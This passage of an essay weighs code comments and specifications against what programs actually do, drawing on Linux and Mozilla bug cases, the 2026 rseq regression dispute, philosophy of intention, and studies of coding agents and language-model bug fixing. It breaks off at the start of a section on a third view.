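# When Code Comments Contradict the Code: Weighing Stated Intent Against Observed Behavior

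## How code comments come to disagree with the code

A code comment is a note in ordinary language that a programmer writes inside the source code of a program. The compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for a machine, skips every comment, so comments have no effect on what the program does. They are there for people. In the programming language C, anything between `/*` and `*/` is a comment:

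```
/* Returns the price in euros. */
int get_price(void) { return price_in_cents; }
```

This made-up function runs without errors. According to its comment it returns euros, but it actually returns cents. Somebody made a mistake, but we can't tell from these two lines what it was. The author may have wanted euros and forgotten to divide by a hundred, or a colleague may have later switched the whole program to cents without updating the comment.

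A code comment states intent by describing what a program does or should do. Observed behavior is what people can see the program do, from its code, its runs or its records. Software engineers have been building tools to catch disagreements between the two since 2007. The problem now extends well beyond comments, because AI systems that write software also read and produce a great deal of text about code.

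### What programmers put in comments

Large programs contain many comments. In their 2007 paper *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues counted about 1.0 million lines of comments and 5.0 million lines of source code in Linux.

Many comments describe what the code does. A typical one, placed above a function (a named piece of a program that other pieces can call), is "Removes the account from the database". Other comments set a rule for whoever calls the function. Tan, Yuan and Zhou, in a short paper that preceded iComment, cite a Linux function named do_acct_process(), which may fail if anything other than do_exit() calls it, a restriction recorded in a comment. Juan Zhai's group sorted 5,000 comment sentences from four Java libraries and used a separate "how-to-use" category for requirements on the user of a piece of code. Programmers also use comments to give reasons. In 2017 the developers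 of the database Cassandra added one to explain why a variable dating from 2015 had the odd name "nulls".

A comment that describes a function is false if the function does something else, but a comment that states a rule does not become false when code breaks it, just as a speed limit does not become false when someone speeds.

### What counts as an inconsistency

A code-comment inconsistency exists when a comment and the code it describes cannot both be right. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, give a formal version. They start from a method M (Java's word for a function) and its comment C. A programmer then changes the method, M → M′, and leaves the comment as it was:

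Inconsistency(M, C) = 1 if f(M′) ≠ g(C), and 0 otherwise.

Here f(M′) is what the changed code does, and g(C) is what the old comment means. In one example, a method that used to return a list of icon sets now returns a more general kind of collection, but the comment still describes the return value as a list.

Every comment leaves out most of what the code does, so a comment should count as inconsistent only if it contradicts the code. Zhong and colleagues use this standard. They checked 600 comment edits labelled in an existing dataset as repairs of inconsistencies and found that 274 (45.67%) were not. In 219 of those 274, the developer had only added or removed information. An edit to a comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment was wrong.

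A mismatch under the formula also doesn't show whether the code or the comment is wrong. Zhong and colleagues then define the repair task as finding a new comment C′ such that f(M′) = g(C′), which keeps the code fixed and changes only the comment. This assumes the code is correct, which is sensible when a programmer has just changed it on purpose, but the assumption can fail.

### Two cases that look the same

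Both of the following cases concern locks. When a program runs several tasks at once, two of them may change the same data at the same moment and corrupt it. A lock prevents this because only one task can hold it at a time.

The first case comes from a Linux driver, the code that operates a particular piece of hardware. The comment above the function reset_hardware() was "Caller must hold instance lock!", but another function, in2000_bus_reset(), called reset_hardware() without taking the lock. Tan and colleagues reported the mismatch, and the Linux developers confirmed that it was a bug and fixed the code.

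The second comes from Mozilla, the family of programs that includes the Firefox browser. The comment above ConvertToSID() also required callers to hold a lock, the cache lock, but one caller, ServerSessionIDLookup(), released it before making the call. The code was right, and the comment's requirement was out of date. Tan and colleagues reported this mismatch too, and the developer replied, "I should have removed that comment about needing to hold the lock".

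The two comments have nearly the same wording, and both callers break the rule in the same way, so a program that compares comments with code will raise the same alarm for each. But the Linux case required adding a lock, while the other required deleting the comment. Deleting the Linux comment instead would have left the bug in place and removed the warning about it. Someone who knew the code determined the right fix in each case.

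Tan and colleagues call the Linux kind of mismatch a bug and the Mozilla kind a bad comment, meaning that the code is correct and the comment is wrong. Their tool found 33 bugs and 27 bad comments.

A bad comment does damage only when someone acts on it. Elsewhere in Mozilla, a comment gave the wrong command for releasing a piece of memory, and a programmer who followed it introduced a bug. The comment and the new code agreed, but both were wrong, so agreement between a comment and code doesn't prove that either is correct.

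*Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) examined Apache Software Foundation projects and found that changes that left a comment inconsistent were around 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug-introducing change than consistent ones. The study used an AI model, GPT-3.5, to identify inconsistent comments. The association may not be causal, since hurried work on difficult code could produce both outdated comments and bugs.

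### How comments rot

Comment rot occurs when a comment that was once true becomes false as the code changes. It happens because compilers and tests don't check whether comments are accurate. If a programmer renames a function but misses one of the places that call it, the program will usually not compile, but missing a comment causes no error. Tests don't catch the outdated comment either, because they only run the code. Tan and colleagues write that developers may lack the motivation or time to update a comment, or may forget.

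Even a small edit can make a comment wrong. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues describe a developer on the project Alluxio who renamed a variable from mIn to mStream. One comment still used the old name and wasn't corrected for 20 days. In bitcoinj, a Java library for Bitcoin, a developer fixed a misspelled setting that had kept connection timeouts from working. The usage example in a nearby comment kept the misspelling, so anyone who copied the example would have reintroduced the bug.

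Other comments go stale because of a change in another file. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) searched a recent version of the Linux kernel for comments that mention functions by name. Of the 83,241 mentions they found, 869 referred to functions that used to exist but no longer did. One of these comments, written in January 2010, mentions hw_perf_group_sched_in(). The developers deleted that function in April 2010, but the comment remained for about fifteen years, along with a branch of code beside it that could no longer run. Sun and colleagues submitted a patch to remove both.

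In 60.5% of the references whose target Sun and colleagues could trace, the function was in a different file from the comment. Someone who deletes such a function will probably not see the comment. The 869 cases are about 1% of all mentions, but the search covered only function names followed by parentheses. It would miss a comment that gets every name right but describes the code incorrectly.

Some comments are false from the start. Linux developers renamed one function in 2018, but a comment written in 2021 uses the old name, probably because its author copied it from older code.

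### How often comments keep up

The best-known figure on the subject comes from *Do code and comments co-evolve?* (Fluri, Würsch and Gall, 2007), which studied the histories of three open-source programs (ArgoUML, Azureus and JDT Core). It found that 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the associated code change. This does not show that programmers nearly always update their comments, because the figure leaves out code changes that should have led to a comment change but did not.

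The percentage, however, is a share of comment changes, not code changes. Suppose programmers change 1,000 functions, and 40 of those changes lead somebody to edit a comment, 39 at once and one a month later. The share of prompt edits is then 97.5%, although 960 functions changed while their comments did not. The percentage excludes comments that went stale and were never repaired.

Wen and colleagues explain that, even among comment changes, the 97% figure covers only those prompted by a code change. These were 23% of all comment changes in ArgoUML, 52% in Azureus and 43% in JDT Core. The figure does show that late repairs are rare among the repairs people make. Unless programmers hardly ever overlook a comment, that is discouraging, because an overlooked comment then tends to stay overlooked.

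Wen and colleagues measured how often comments change when code does. They took the complete histories of 1,500 popular Java projects, about 3.3 million commits (saved sets of changes), and extracted 1.3 billion individual changes to code and comments. When a method changed, its own comments also changed in 7% of cases, and the comment on the surrounding class changed in 13%. These cases may overlap completely, partly or not at all, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with some comment change.

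Wen and colleagues stress that the remaining 80% or more are not all inconsistencies. Most edits to code leave a good comment true. The likelihood of a comment change also depended heavily on the kind of edit. Changes to variable declarations were among the most likely to come with a comment change and renamings among the least likely, which fits the Alluxio case.

To see what developers repair, the group read 500 commits whose messages suggested an updated or outdated comment. Of these, 362 concerned comments, and they fell into 69 types of change, 25 of which were relevant to inconsistency. The largest family, with 136 commits, dealt with what the program does. In 35 of those, the developer corrected a wrong description of the logic, in 25 the developer updated the comment to match new logic, and in 53 nothing was wrong and the developer only added detail. Because the sample includes only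 commits whose messages mention comments, the search would have missed most conflicts that developers settled by correcting the code, as in the Linux driver.

### Coding agents as readers and writers

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. A coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit files and run commands, so it can finish a software task by itself. It usually submits the result as a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description, which others review before it enters the project.

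Two studies have measured how often AI agents update documentation when they change code. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found that five agents changed at least one documentation file in 36.8% of 29,669 pull requests. The agents changed documentation more often when adding features (44.8%) than when fixing bugs (23.2%). In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) found a similar rate, 37.0% of 28,574 pull requests. When code and documentation changed in separate commits, the code changed first 82.5% of the time.

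The close match is not independent confirmation, because both studies used the same collection of pull requests. The collection ends in August 2025, and agents have changed a good deal since then. Both studies counted separate files, such as manuals and README pages, and ignored comments inside the code. Some of the 63.2% will have needed no new documentation.

It is also unclear whether people do better than agents. Schreck, Dallmeier and Zimmermann (2007) found in *How Documentation Evolves Over Time* that 32.6% of all changes to the programming environment Eclipse touched documentation, but they studied documentation within source code, so the numbers are not directly comparable. One of De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's results does echo the older work on comments. When an agent had changed a code file without touching documentation, a later pull request changed the file along with some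 documentation within 90 days in 24.0% of cases. For files whose first change did come with documentation, the figure was 48.2%.

Agents both produce and depend on stated intent. Many begin by reading an instruction file, in which developers record how a project works and which conventions to follow. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 2026). In the 557 working sessions that Gao and Chen analysed, such files accounted for 35.4% of the agents' interactions with documentation, compared with 1.3% for API reference manuals.

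An agent using an external tool, such as a database or a mail service, relies on a description of what the tool does and usually never sees the tool's code. Reviewers of an agent's pull request similarly rely on a description, which the agent wrote. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) stresses how much reviewers depend on this description to learn what a change is for.

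Any of these texts can be false, and no compiler checks them. Tan and colleagues could ask the developers, but a programmer or an agent in the middle of a task often has nobody to ask and must still write the next function, call the tool or approve the change. When the text and the behavior disagree, which should they believe and act on?

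## The case for trusting what the code does

One answer is to trust the code, because the computer runs it and skips the comments. Anyone who wants to know what a program will do should therefore read it or run it, and correct any comment that disagrees. A developer who tells a coding agent to follow the existing code over its written instructions takes the same view.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its kernel (the core of the operating system), makes this case especially bluntly. In an April 2026 mailing-list discussion, he wrote that "documented behavior" has "absolutely no relevance" Torvalds (2026), in *[REGRESSION] rseq*.

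### Testing reaches the code and misses the comment

Tan and colleagues point out that tests cannot show whether a comment still holds, because they run only the code. An error in code usually causes a visible problem, such as a failed test, a crash, or a customer bill that is a hundred times too high. Because a wrong comment causes no such problem, one in Linux could mention a deleted function for fifteen years. As people use a program, they gradually find and fix errors in the code, while errors in the comments remain. When old code and an old comment disagree, the comment is therefore more likely to be wrong.

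How much more likely the code is to be right than the comment depends on whether anyone has exercised the disputed behavior. A missing lock, for instance, may never cause a collision during a test. The Linux driver that reset its hardware without the lock shipped in kernel version 2.6.11.

Tools can test some comments. Tan and colleagues' tool extracted 1,832 rules from comments and compared them with the code. This works for comments that state a definite rule, such as which lock to hold, but much less well for comments that explain a reason.

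### Other programs depend on actual behavior

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, spent years changing software that many other programs used, and found that even the simplest change made something fail in a distant system. His observation, now known as Hyrum's law, applies to any API, the set of functions through which one program uses another. The law, as Feathers quotes it in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. For example, the documentation may not guarantee any particular speed, but users get used to a certain speed and their programs fail when it drops.

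The Linux kernel's developers have a rule that a new kernel must not break a program that worked on the old one. They call such a breakage a regression. *Handling regressions*, in the kernel's documentation, collects Torvalds's statements about the rule, which exists so that people can upgrade without fear. The rule applies even if the manual warned against what the program did, or if the program only worked because of a kernel bug.

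A Linux feature called restartable sequences, or rseq, put the rule to a hard test in April 2026. It lets a program carry out a few steps on data belonging to one processor core and abandon them if the kernel interrupts. The kernel shares a small record with the program for this purpose, and the record's `cpu_id_start` field holds the number of the core.

Thomas Gleixner (2026), a kernel developer, explained the history in the same discussion. According to the documentation, programs may only read the field, and the kernel is guaranteed to update it when a task moves to another core. In practice, the kernel rewrote the field almost every time it returned control to the program, whether or not anything had changed. TCMalloc, a Google library that allocates memory to programs, stored its own data in the field and relied on the kernel's next write to wipe that data at the right time.

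The constant rewriting slowed some workloads by up to 15%, so in version 6.19 the developers stopped it and kept only the updates guaranteed in the documentation. This broke TCMalloc. Mathias Stearn (2026), who opened the discussion with a report on behalf of MongoDB, a database, found that a program could now be given the same piece of memory again while still using it, which can corrupt any data. MongoDB's latest releases will not start on kernel 6.19 or later.

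Gleixner preferred to say this was not a regression, because the kernel had kept its documented promise and a debugging mode had always killed programs that wrote to the field. Torvalds replied that they could not say that if the change affected real users, and that a debugging mode those users never switched on was irrelevant. A week after Stearn's report, Gleixner (2026), in *[patch 01/10] rseq*, restored the constant rewriting for existing programs, under the title "Revert to historical performance killing behaviour". A list of patches quoted by Stearn (2026), in *[PATCHv2] arm64/entry*, shows that by June the developers had added the patch to kernel 7.0, along with a faster mode that programs can opt into, where the kernel enforces the read-only rule.

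The new mode fits Torvalds's view better than it may seem to. Torvalds wrote that intent is "only wishful thinking" unless developers enforce it with a check. Most new Linux system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) therefore reject settings that have no meaning yet. Otherwise programs would pass in random values, and the developers could never give those settings a meaning. On this view, a programmer who cares about a rule should enforce it in the code.

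### What wrong comments do to their readers

In Mozilla, the function PR_strdup() copies a piece of text into newly reserved memory. A program has to free that memory with the command that matches how it was reserved, which is PR_free(). But the comment in the file nsCRT.h read "must use delete[] to free the memory", and the code in another file, nsComponentManager.cpp, used delete[]. Mozilla's bug report 172131 lists both mistakes, and Tan and colleagues attribute the one in the code to the one in the comment. A programmer who had ignored the comment and looked at how PR_strdup() reserves its memory would have avoided the bug.

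Misleading comments did more damage in a second Mozilla case. Comments on eight functions for sending and receiving data stated that the function "blocks", meaning that the program waits until the operation is complete. But whether the program waits depends on how the programmer has set up the connection. According to another bug report, the comments had led "numerous Mozilla developers" to draw the wrong conclusion and write some very wrong code.

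Tan and colleagues also found at least 62 bug reports in FreeBSD, another operating system, that were only about incorrect or confusing comments. These reports show that developers think bad comments are worth fixing, but not how often such comments lead to bugs, and nobody files a report when a correct comment prevents a bug.

An experiment gives better evidence of what comments do to readers. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that check whether a result has some property and raise an error if it does not. The material was 26 short functions. Each had one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by a language model, and each assertion appeared in five versions:

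- with a comment that matched it exactly
- with a comment that was stricter than the assertion
- with a comment that was looser ("under-specified")
- with a comment that both added and left out conditions ("incorrect")
- with no comment

Each participant saw ten of the resulting 260 items. They were told to assume the function was correct and to decide whether the assertion fitted it.

Participants were not significantly more accurate with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact, and those with an exact comment took longer (about 115 seconds against 94). They were least accurate with under-specified comments, answering correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment. Only the difference between under-specified and exact comments was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). Yet participants were more confident with an under-specified comment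 than with none (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99, p = 0.005).

This supports the position less than it first appears to. The accuracy result is fairly weak because the study made several comparisons without correcting for their number. Kaufman and Murali report a significant drop for comments that left something out, but none for "incorrect" ones. All participants could also read a description of the function, so no group worked from code alone.

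Code determines what a program does, but a person reading it can still get it wrong. The study's largest effect was that participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Only 10% of participants noticed that its incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list.

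### Answering questions from source code and from summaries

If comments leave out what matters, a reader with the source should be able to answer questions that a reader with a summary cannot. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested this with a language model as the reader. The study used 15 classes (bundles of related functions) from three Python projects, with three questions about the behavior of each class based on its test file. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never saw the tests. It answered all 45 questions four times, each time working from a different kind of text, and a model from another company graded the answers.

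| What the model read | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full source code | 27 of 45 | 1,124 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 165 |
| Summary by a small model, Qwen-3B | 4 of 45 | 180 |
| Function headings and the programmers' own descriptions | 6 of 45 | 212 |

No summary led to a correct answer when the source had failed to. The strong model's summaries did no better than the small model's, so poor summarising does not explain this.

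The difference in length may explain the result. The source was more than five times as long as any of the other texts, and the summaries were limited to 180 tokens. The experiment shows that a short text loses most of the detail about behavior, as nearly every comment does, but not that prose is worse than code at equal length. The summaries also described existing code, so the study did not test what happens when a text and the code conflict. And because the questions came from tests, they were all about what the code does, not why the programmers wrote it that way or whether they should have.

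### From what a program does to what it should do

Code is the authority on what a program does. It is easy to slide from there to treating it as the authority on what the program should do, and the Linux driver shows where that goes wrong. The comment required callers of reset_hardware() to hold a lock. Someone who trusts only the code could reason as follows:

1. The code determines what the program does.
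2. The code calls reset_hardware() without taking the lock.
3. So callers don't need the lock, and the comment is out of date.

The first two statements are true but the third is false, as the kernel's developers confirmed when they added the lock. The same reasoning happens to give the right answer for Mozilla's ConvertToSID(), so it does not distinguish bugs from bad comments.

Reading more code would not have helped much. Tan and colleagues note that only two places in Linux called reset_hardware(), too few to reveal a pattern. If every caller of a function fails to acquire the lock, the code is consistent but wrong. They report that at least 10 of the 33 bugs they found would have been very hard or impossible to detect from the source code alone. Tests have the same limit because they compare the program's result with one that somebody has decided is right, and that decision is a statement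 of intent.

Defenders of this position can reply that once people rely on a behavior, it becomes the requirement, whatever the author meant. Torvalds wrote in 2023 that when programs depend on kernel bugs, the bugs "become features pretty much by definition". The reason, according to a 2018 message reproduced in Leemhuis (2026), in *[PATCH v1] docs*, is that as far as the user was concerned, "it wasn't buggy".

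Suppose a function called get_price() is documented in a comment as returning euros but actually returns cents, and twenty online shops already divide its result by a hundred. If a programmer changes the function to return euros, every price in those shops will be a hundredth of the correct amount. The right fix is to change the comment, even if the function's author meant it to return euros.

That is a good reply for get_price(), but it makes the behavior binding because people rely on it, and the code does not show whether anyone does. The kernel's rule also rests on reliance. Torvalds has said that the rule never meant that behavior cannot change. Developers may change anything as long as no user's work breaks, with exceptions mainly for huge security holes and for breakages that someone reports only years later, when most people depend on the new behavior. Inside the kernel, developers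 change functions all the time, provided they also fix the code that calls them. The function reset_hardware() is internal to the kernel, and there is no sign that anyone relied on the missing lock, so the reply does not support the argument about the driver.

Users can also rely on incompatible behavior. TCMalloc overwrites `cpu_id_start`, so any other library in the same program that reads the field for its documented purpose gets a wrong value. Florian Weimer (2026) objected in the rseq discussion that the feature was meant for several libraries to share without coordination. Gleixner warned that a single abuser could "own" a shared interface forever and force everybody else to give up. Torvalds answered that this had always been the rule, and blamed the kernel developers for not enforcing their restriction. The rule protects TCMalloc's users, but libraries that followed the documentation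 still can't use the feature when TCMalloc is in the same program.

Stearn's report described a second fault, in the kernel for arm64 processors. The kernel no longer made a program abandon its steps after an interruption on the same core, although the documentation guaranteed that it would. Gleixner called this fault "just a boring bug". The documentation matched the kernel's long-standing behavior, so there was nothing to argue about.

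New code hasn't existed long enough for anyone to rely on its behavior. If a coding agent wrote a function this morning, the defenders' reply gives no reason to prefer what the function does to what someone asked for.

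## The case for trusting what the code was meant to do

A new function can only be judged by what somebody wanted it to do. If a programmer asked for prices in euros and get_price() returns cents, the function is wrong, even if it returns cents every time. People who trust stated intent judge older code the same way. They think the comment states what the program should do, so when the code disagrees with it, the code should be fixed.

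### The shopping list and the detective

A distinction from the philosophy of action clarifies this position. In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man shopping around town with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Frost (2012) quotes the passage in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*.

Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", and the man comes home with margarine. In Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and he can't put it right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. The detective's record, however, is wrong, and the detective should correct it by making that change. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).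 Frost thinks the term misleading and prefers to distinguish mistakes in what a person does from mistakes in what a person believes, which is the only distinction the argument about comments needs.

A comment can be either sort of text. "Caller must hold instance lock!" is like a shopping list because it tells other programmers what to do. "Returns the price in euros" is like the detective's record if the author wrote it after the function to save readers time, but like a list if the author wrote it first and then wrote the function to match. The words are the same either way, so a reader often can't tell which it is. Instruction files for coding agents also mix rules and descriptions.

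Anscombe's example shows how code can be at fault even though it determines everything the program does. In the same way, the man bought the wrong thing even though the contents of his basket determine what he bought. But the example doesn't establish which comments should be trusted over the code.

### What makes a program incorrect

Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, draws a similar line for programs. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, starts from the definition of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others:

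Gcd(x, y, z) means: z = max {w : w divides x and w divides y}

For example, 48 and 18 have the common divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6, so z is 6.

By itself this is a piece of mathematics and has nothing to do with any program. It becomes a specification, a statement of what a program is required to do, only when somebody gives it what Turner calls "normative governance" over a program. The program is then correct if every answer it gives fits the definition:

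∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z))

Here P(x, y, z) means that the program, given x and y, returns z.

Turner then imagines someone who finds the same program on a piece of paper, doesn't know the programming language, and runs it on various numbers to see what it does. This person guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The formula is now a theory about the program, tested by the same condition as before.

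Suppose the program returns 3 for 48 and 18. Two people with the same formula can see this output and respond differently, only because they disagree about what the formula is for. The one who treats it as a specification will keep it and repair the program, while the one who treats it as a theory will keep the program and give up the formula.

Without a specification, returning 3 isn't an error. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives a shorter example, the single line of Python `return sorted(list)`, which puts "Zebra" before "apple" because Python sorts capital letters first. This is a bug only if the programmer wanted the sort to ignore case, and the line alone can't show whether they did.

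Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, disagrees with Turner's wider views, denying that programs must have purposes. But the argument here needs only the weaker claim that a program can't be faulty if nobody wanted anything from it, because calling a program buggy means comparing it with some intention, written or not.

### Errors that code repeats consistently

A reader who has only the code must guess from patterns what it was meant to do. If nineteen callers of a function take a lock and one doesn't, the one that doesn't probably has a bug. Several tools already looked for bugs this way when Tan's group built iComment. The group judged that at least 37 of the 60 inconsistencies iComment found would have been very hard or impossible to find with such tools.

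Only some of the 37 cases support trusting the comment. The 37 include all 27 bad comments, which a tool that ignores comments can't find. These are a reason to read comments, but the comment was wrong in every one. The other ten or more cases are bugs, where the comment was right and the code gave too little sign of a problem.

Such a bug can be a mistake that every caller makes, or it can be in code with too few examples to form a pattern, like the calls to reset_hardware(). Another Linux function, pci_seq_start(), went through a list without taking a lock, and Tan and colleagues found only one place where the code did this. The clue was a comment beside it, "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?", and the developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. Patterns also can't establish every rule. If function A calls another function a thousand times and function B calls it once,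 B's call may break a rule or may just be unusual.

Inferring rules from patterns in code works when there are enough good examples. Tan and colleagues say that earlier tools might have caught another of their Linux bugs, a call to ata_dev_select() without a lock, because many other callers took the lock.

### Where a test gets its expected result

Running the program doesn't establish what its output should be either, because a test needs an expected result to compare the output with. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is correct, and the difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem. A computer can run get_price() on a million products overnight, but somebody has to know what each price should be to check the results.

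For a product that costs €12.50, the function returns 1250. A test that expects 12.50 will fail and reveal the problem, but a tool that gets its expected results by running the existing function will write a test that expects 1250, which will pass. Worse, that test will fail as soon as somebody corrects the function, so the repair will look like the mistake. Such tests can warn programmers that behavior has changed, which is what Linux's rule against regressions requires, but they can't show that the original behavior was right.

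The same danger arises when a language model writes tests for existing code. The model may guess the intended result from the function's name or from common practice. But if it works out the expected result by following the code, it will record any bug as correct behaviour, and asking for more tests will only repeat the error. We can't count on reviewers to notice either. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions, even though they had a description of each function.

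A requirement written independently of the code avoids this circularity. Vitale and colleagues measured how much it helps, using comments instead of tests.

### Comments as a guide to fixing bugs

Vitale and colleagues studied automated bug fixing, in which a language model receives a faulty function and must correct it. Researchers usually delete the comments before training such models, and the group wanted to know whether this removes useful information.

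They collected 116,372 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods from bug fixes that developers published on GitHub between 2011 and 2017. Only about 20% of the methods had comments, and many of those were poor. For example, the only comment on a method that formats various units was "Formatting". So they removed the developers' comments and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method, describing what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what properties it has.

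GPT-3.5 wrote these comments from the corrected version of each method. The group placed them above the faulty version to imitate a project whose developers had properly documented what they wanted. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 400 comments for accuracy, and the median score was 4 out of 5.

The group trained two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, once with comments and once without, then tested each version on 11,637 methods, both with and without comments. A fix counted only if it exactly matched the developer's.

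| Model | Comments in training | Fixed, tested without comments | Fixed, tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

Comments helped in every row, and they helped most when the model had also trained with them. The percentages are low partly because an equally good fix written differently counted as a failure. GPT-4.1, a larger model with no special training for the task, also improved with comments, from 6.11% to 8.63%.

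Comments written from the corrected code may give away the answer, especially those that explain how the method works. The group also trained and tested CodeT5+ without these explanations, because developers may be reluctant to document details that change often. The model still fixed 91% more bugs than the version given no comments. This only partly removes the worry, because GPT-3.5 had also written the other four sentences from the corrected code.

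In the most informative test, the group reversed the procedure by having comments written from the *faulty* methods and giving those to the trained models. Every model did the same as it had without comments, or slightly worse. CodeT5+ fell from 3.26% to 2.92% when it had trained without comments, and from 2.78% to 2.67% when it had trained with them. So extra English text didn't produce the earlier gains. The models needed information about what the method should do, but comments written from the faulty code described only what it already did, and presented the bug as if somebody had intended it.

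Even a comment written from the correct code could mislead a model. One method saved an answer and then notified the rest of the program of the result. CodeT5+ produced a wrong fix when the method's comment included the phrase "catches any exceptions to set in the event", but produced a correct one after the researchers deleted the phrase.

The experiment supports the position only for cases where the comment is right and the code is wrong. Every method in the test contained a bug, and the main set of comments described the correct behavior, so believing the comment was always the right policy. The experiment didn't test outdated comments above working code. The group also estimated that the code contributed more than the comments to nearly all of the successful fixes.

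### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) takes trust in stated intent much further. It proposes that the specification should be the lasting record of a program. Programmers would review and correct the specification, and a coding agent would produce new code from it as needed. If the code and the specification disagreed, programmers would keep the specification.

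A language model first wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering the commands the agent accepts, how it handles errors and long conversations, and the cycle in which it receives a task, uses tools and looks at the results. Monperrus then gave the specification to Claude Code, an existing agent, with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", and Claude Code produced a working agent without manual edits. When the new agent received the same specification and instruction, it produced another agent. Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification and found that both satisfied it.

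This resembles the milestone a programming language reaches when its compiler can compile its own source code. But the generated agent calls a language model to write code, so its success depended on that model as well as on the 926-word specification. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models fail at the task, and leaves open whether the method works for much longer specifications. The paper also describes a team that used OpenAI's Codex to build a million lines of code in five months and treated its documents as the reference. That is evidence that documents can guide a large project, but discarding the code and generating it again would be a much harder test.

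Hyrum's law is also a problem for regeneration. Two programs can satisfy the same specification but differ in any behavior it leaves out, and users will depend on some of that behavior. Monperrus recommends treating behavior that the specification doesn't describe as deliberately undefined. The Linux developers took a similar view of `cpu_id_start`, and they broke TCMalloc when they kept only the documented updates. The proposal suits a new tool with few users much better than an operating system kernel.

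### When the specification is incomplete, wrong or out of date

Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no generally agreed meaning of "specification" that survives close scrutiny. Whatever the definition, a text short enough to read leaves things out. Vitale and colleagues imagine a method that should average a column of numbers, counting empty cells as zero, but crashes on an empty cell. If the comment mentions only the average, a programmer may skip the empty cells instead. Either repair stops the crash and fits the comment, but for a column containing 4, an empty cell and 8, skipping gives an average of 6, while counting the cell as zero gives 4.

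A gap like this limits the position without refuting it. Readers can still use the text to judge the points it covers, and the crash was wrong on any reading. To find the gaps, Monperrus suggests having two engineers or two models implement the same specification independently and comparing what the programs do. Any difference shows that the text is ambiguous, but agreement doesn't prove that it is clear, because both implementers may have made the same guess.

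Errors in the text do more damage, and people do find errors in specifications. In Anscombe's example, the shopping list itself can be wrong. If it includes shark tackle and no shop in Oxford sells any, the shopper has made no mistake. Chen (2021), in *The Content of Practical Knowledge*, discusses another of Anscombe's cases, in which an army doctor told a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier took them out, handed them over and said "You clench them". Chen faults the doctor for giving an order that nobody could carry out.

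A specification can be possible to implement and still call for the wrong thing. Turner describes how developers interview clients, form a theory of what they want, and revise it until it is stable, at which point it becomes a specification. Until then, the theory must be corrected to fit what the clients want, just as the detective's record must be corrected to fit what is in the basket. If the clients wanted dollars and the specification says euros, code that returns euros is correct by the specification, but the specification is wrong about what the clients wanted. The specification therefore has authority only as long as it correctly reports what people want. This matters more if code is disposable because, as Monperrus points out, an error in the specification passes into every program generated from it.

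What people want also changes. The Mozilla comment about ConvertToSID() was an instruction for callers to hold a lock. Its developer no longer stood by it when Tan and colleagues asked, but nobody had deleted it. An old comment is therefore evidence of what somebody once required, and a specification that a team reviews with every change is better evidence of what the team requires now.

### Whose intention counts

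A comment's author may never have had the authority to set requirements. Anscombe's shopper has a reason to follow a list from his wife, but not one he finds on the pavement. Turner's account requires someone to make the definition govern the program, but leaves open who is entitled to do so. In an open-source project, a comment may record a newcomer's guess, and today a language model may have written it.

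Who wrote a specification or comment is a poor guide to whether it has authority. A language model wrote the specification in Monperrus's demonstration, and the text became binding because Monperrus adopted it. A comment can gain authority in the same way, if the people responsible for the code read it and agree to it. A comment without that agreement may still be a useful clue. Whoever wrote "surely we need some locking" in the Linux code was asking a question rather than setting a requirement, but the bug was real.

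## The case for letting neither side win by default

On a third view, the comment and the code are both evidence of what the program should do, and either can be wrong. When the two disagree, a programmer who takes this view looks for more evidence before changing either.

### Two witnesses who contradict each other

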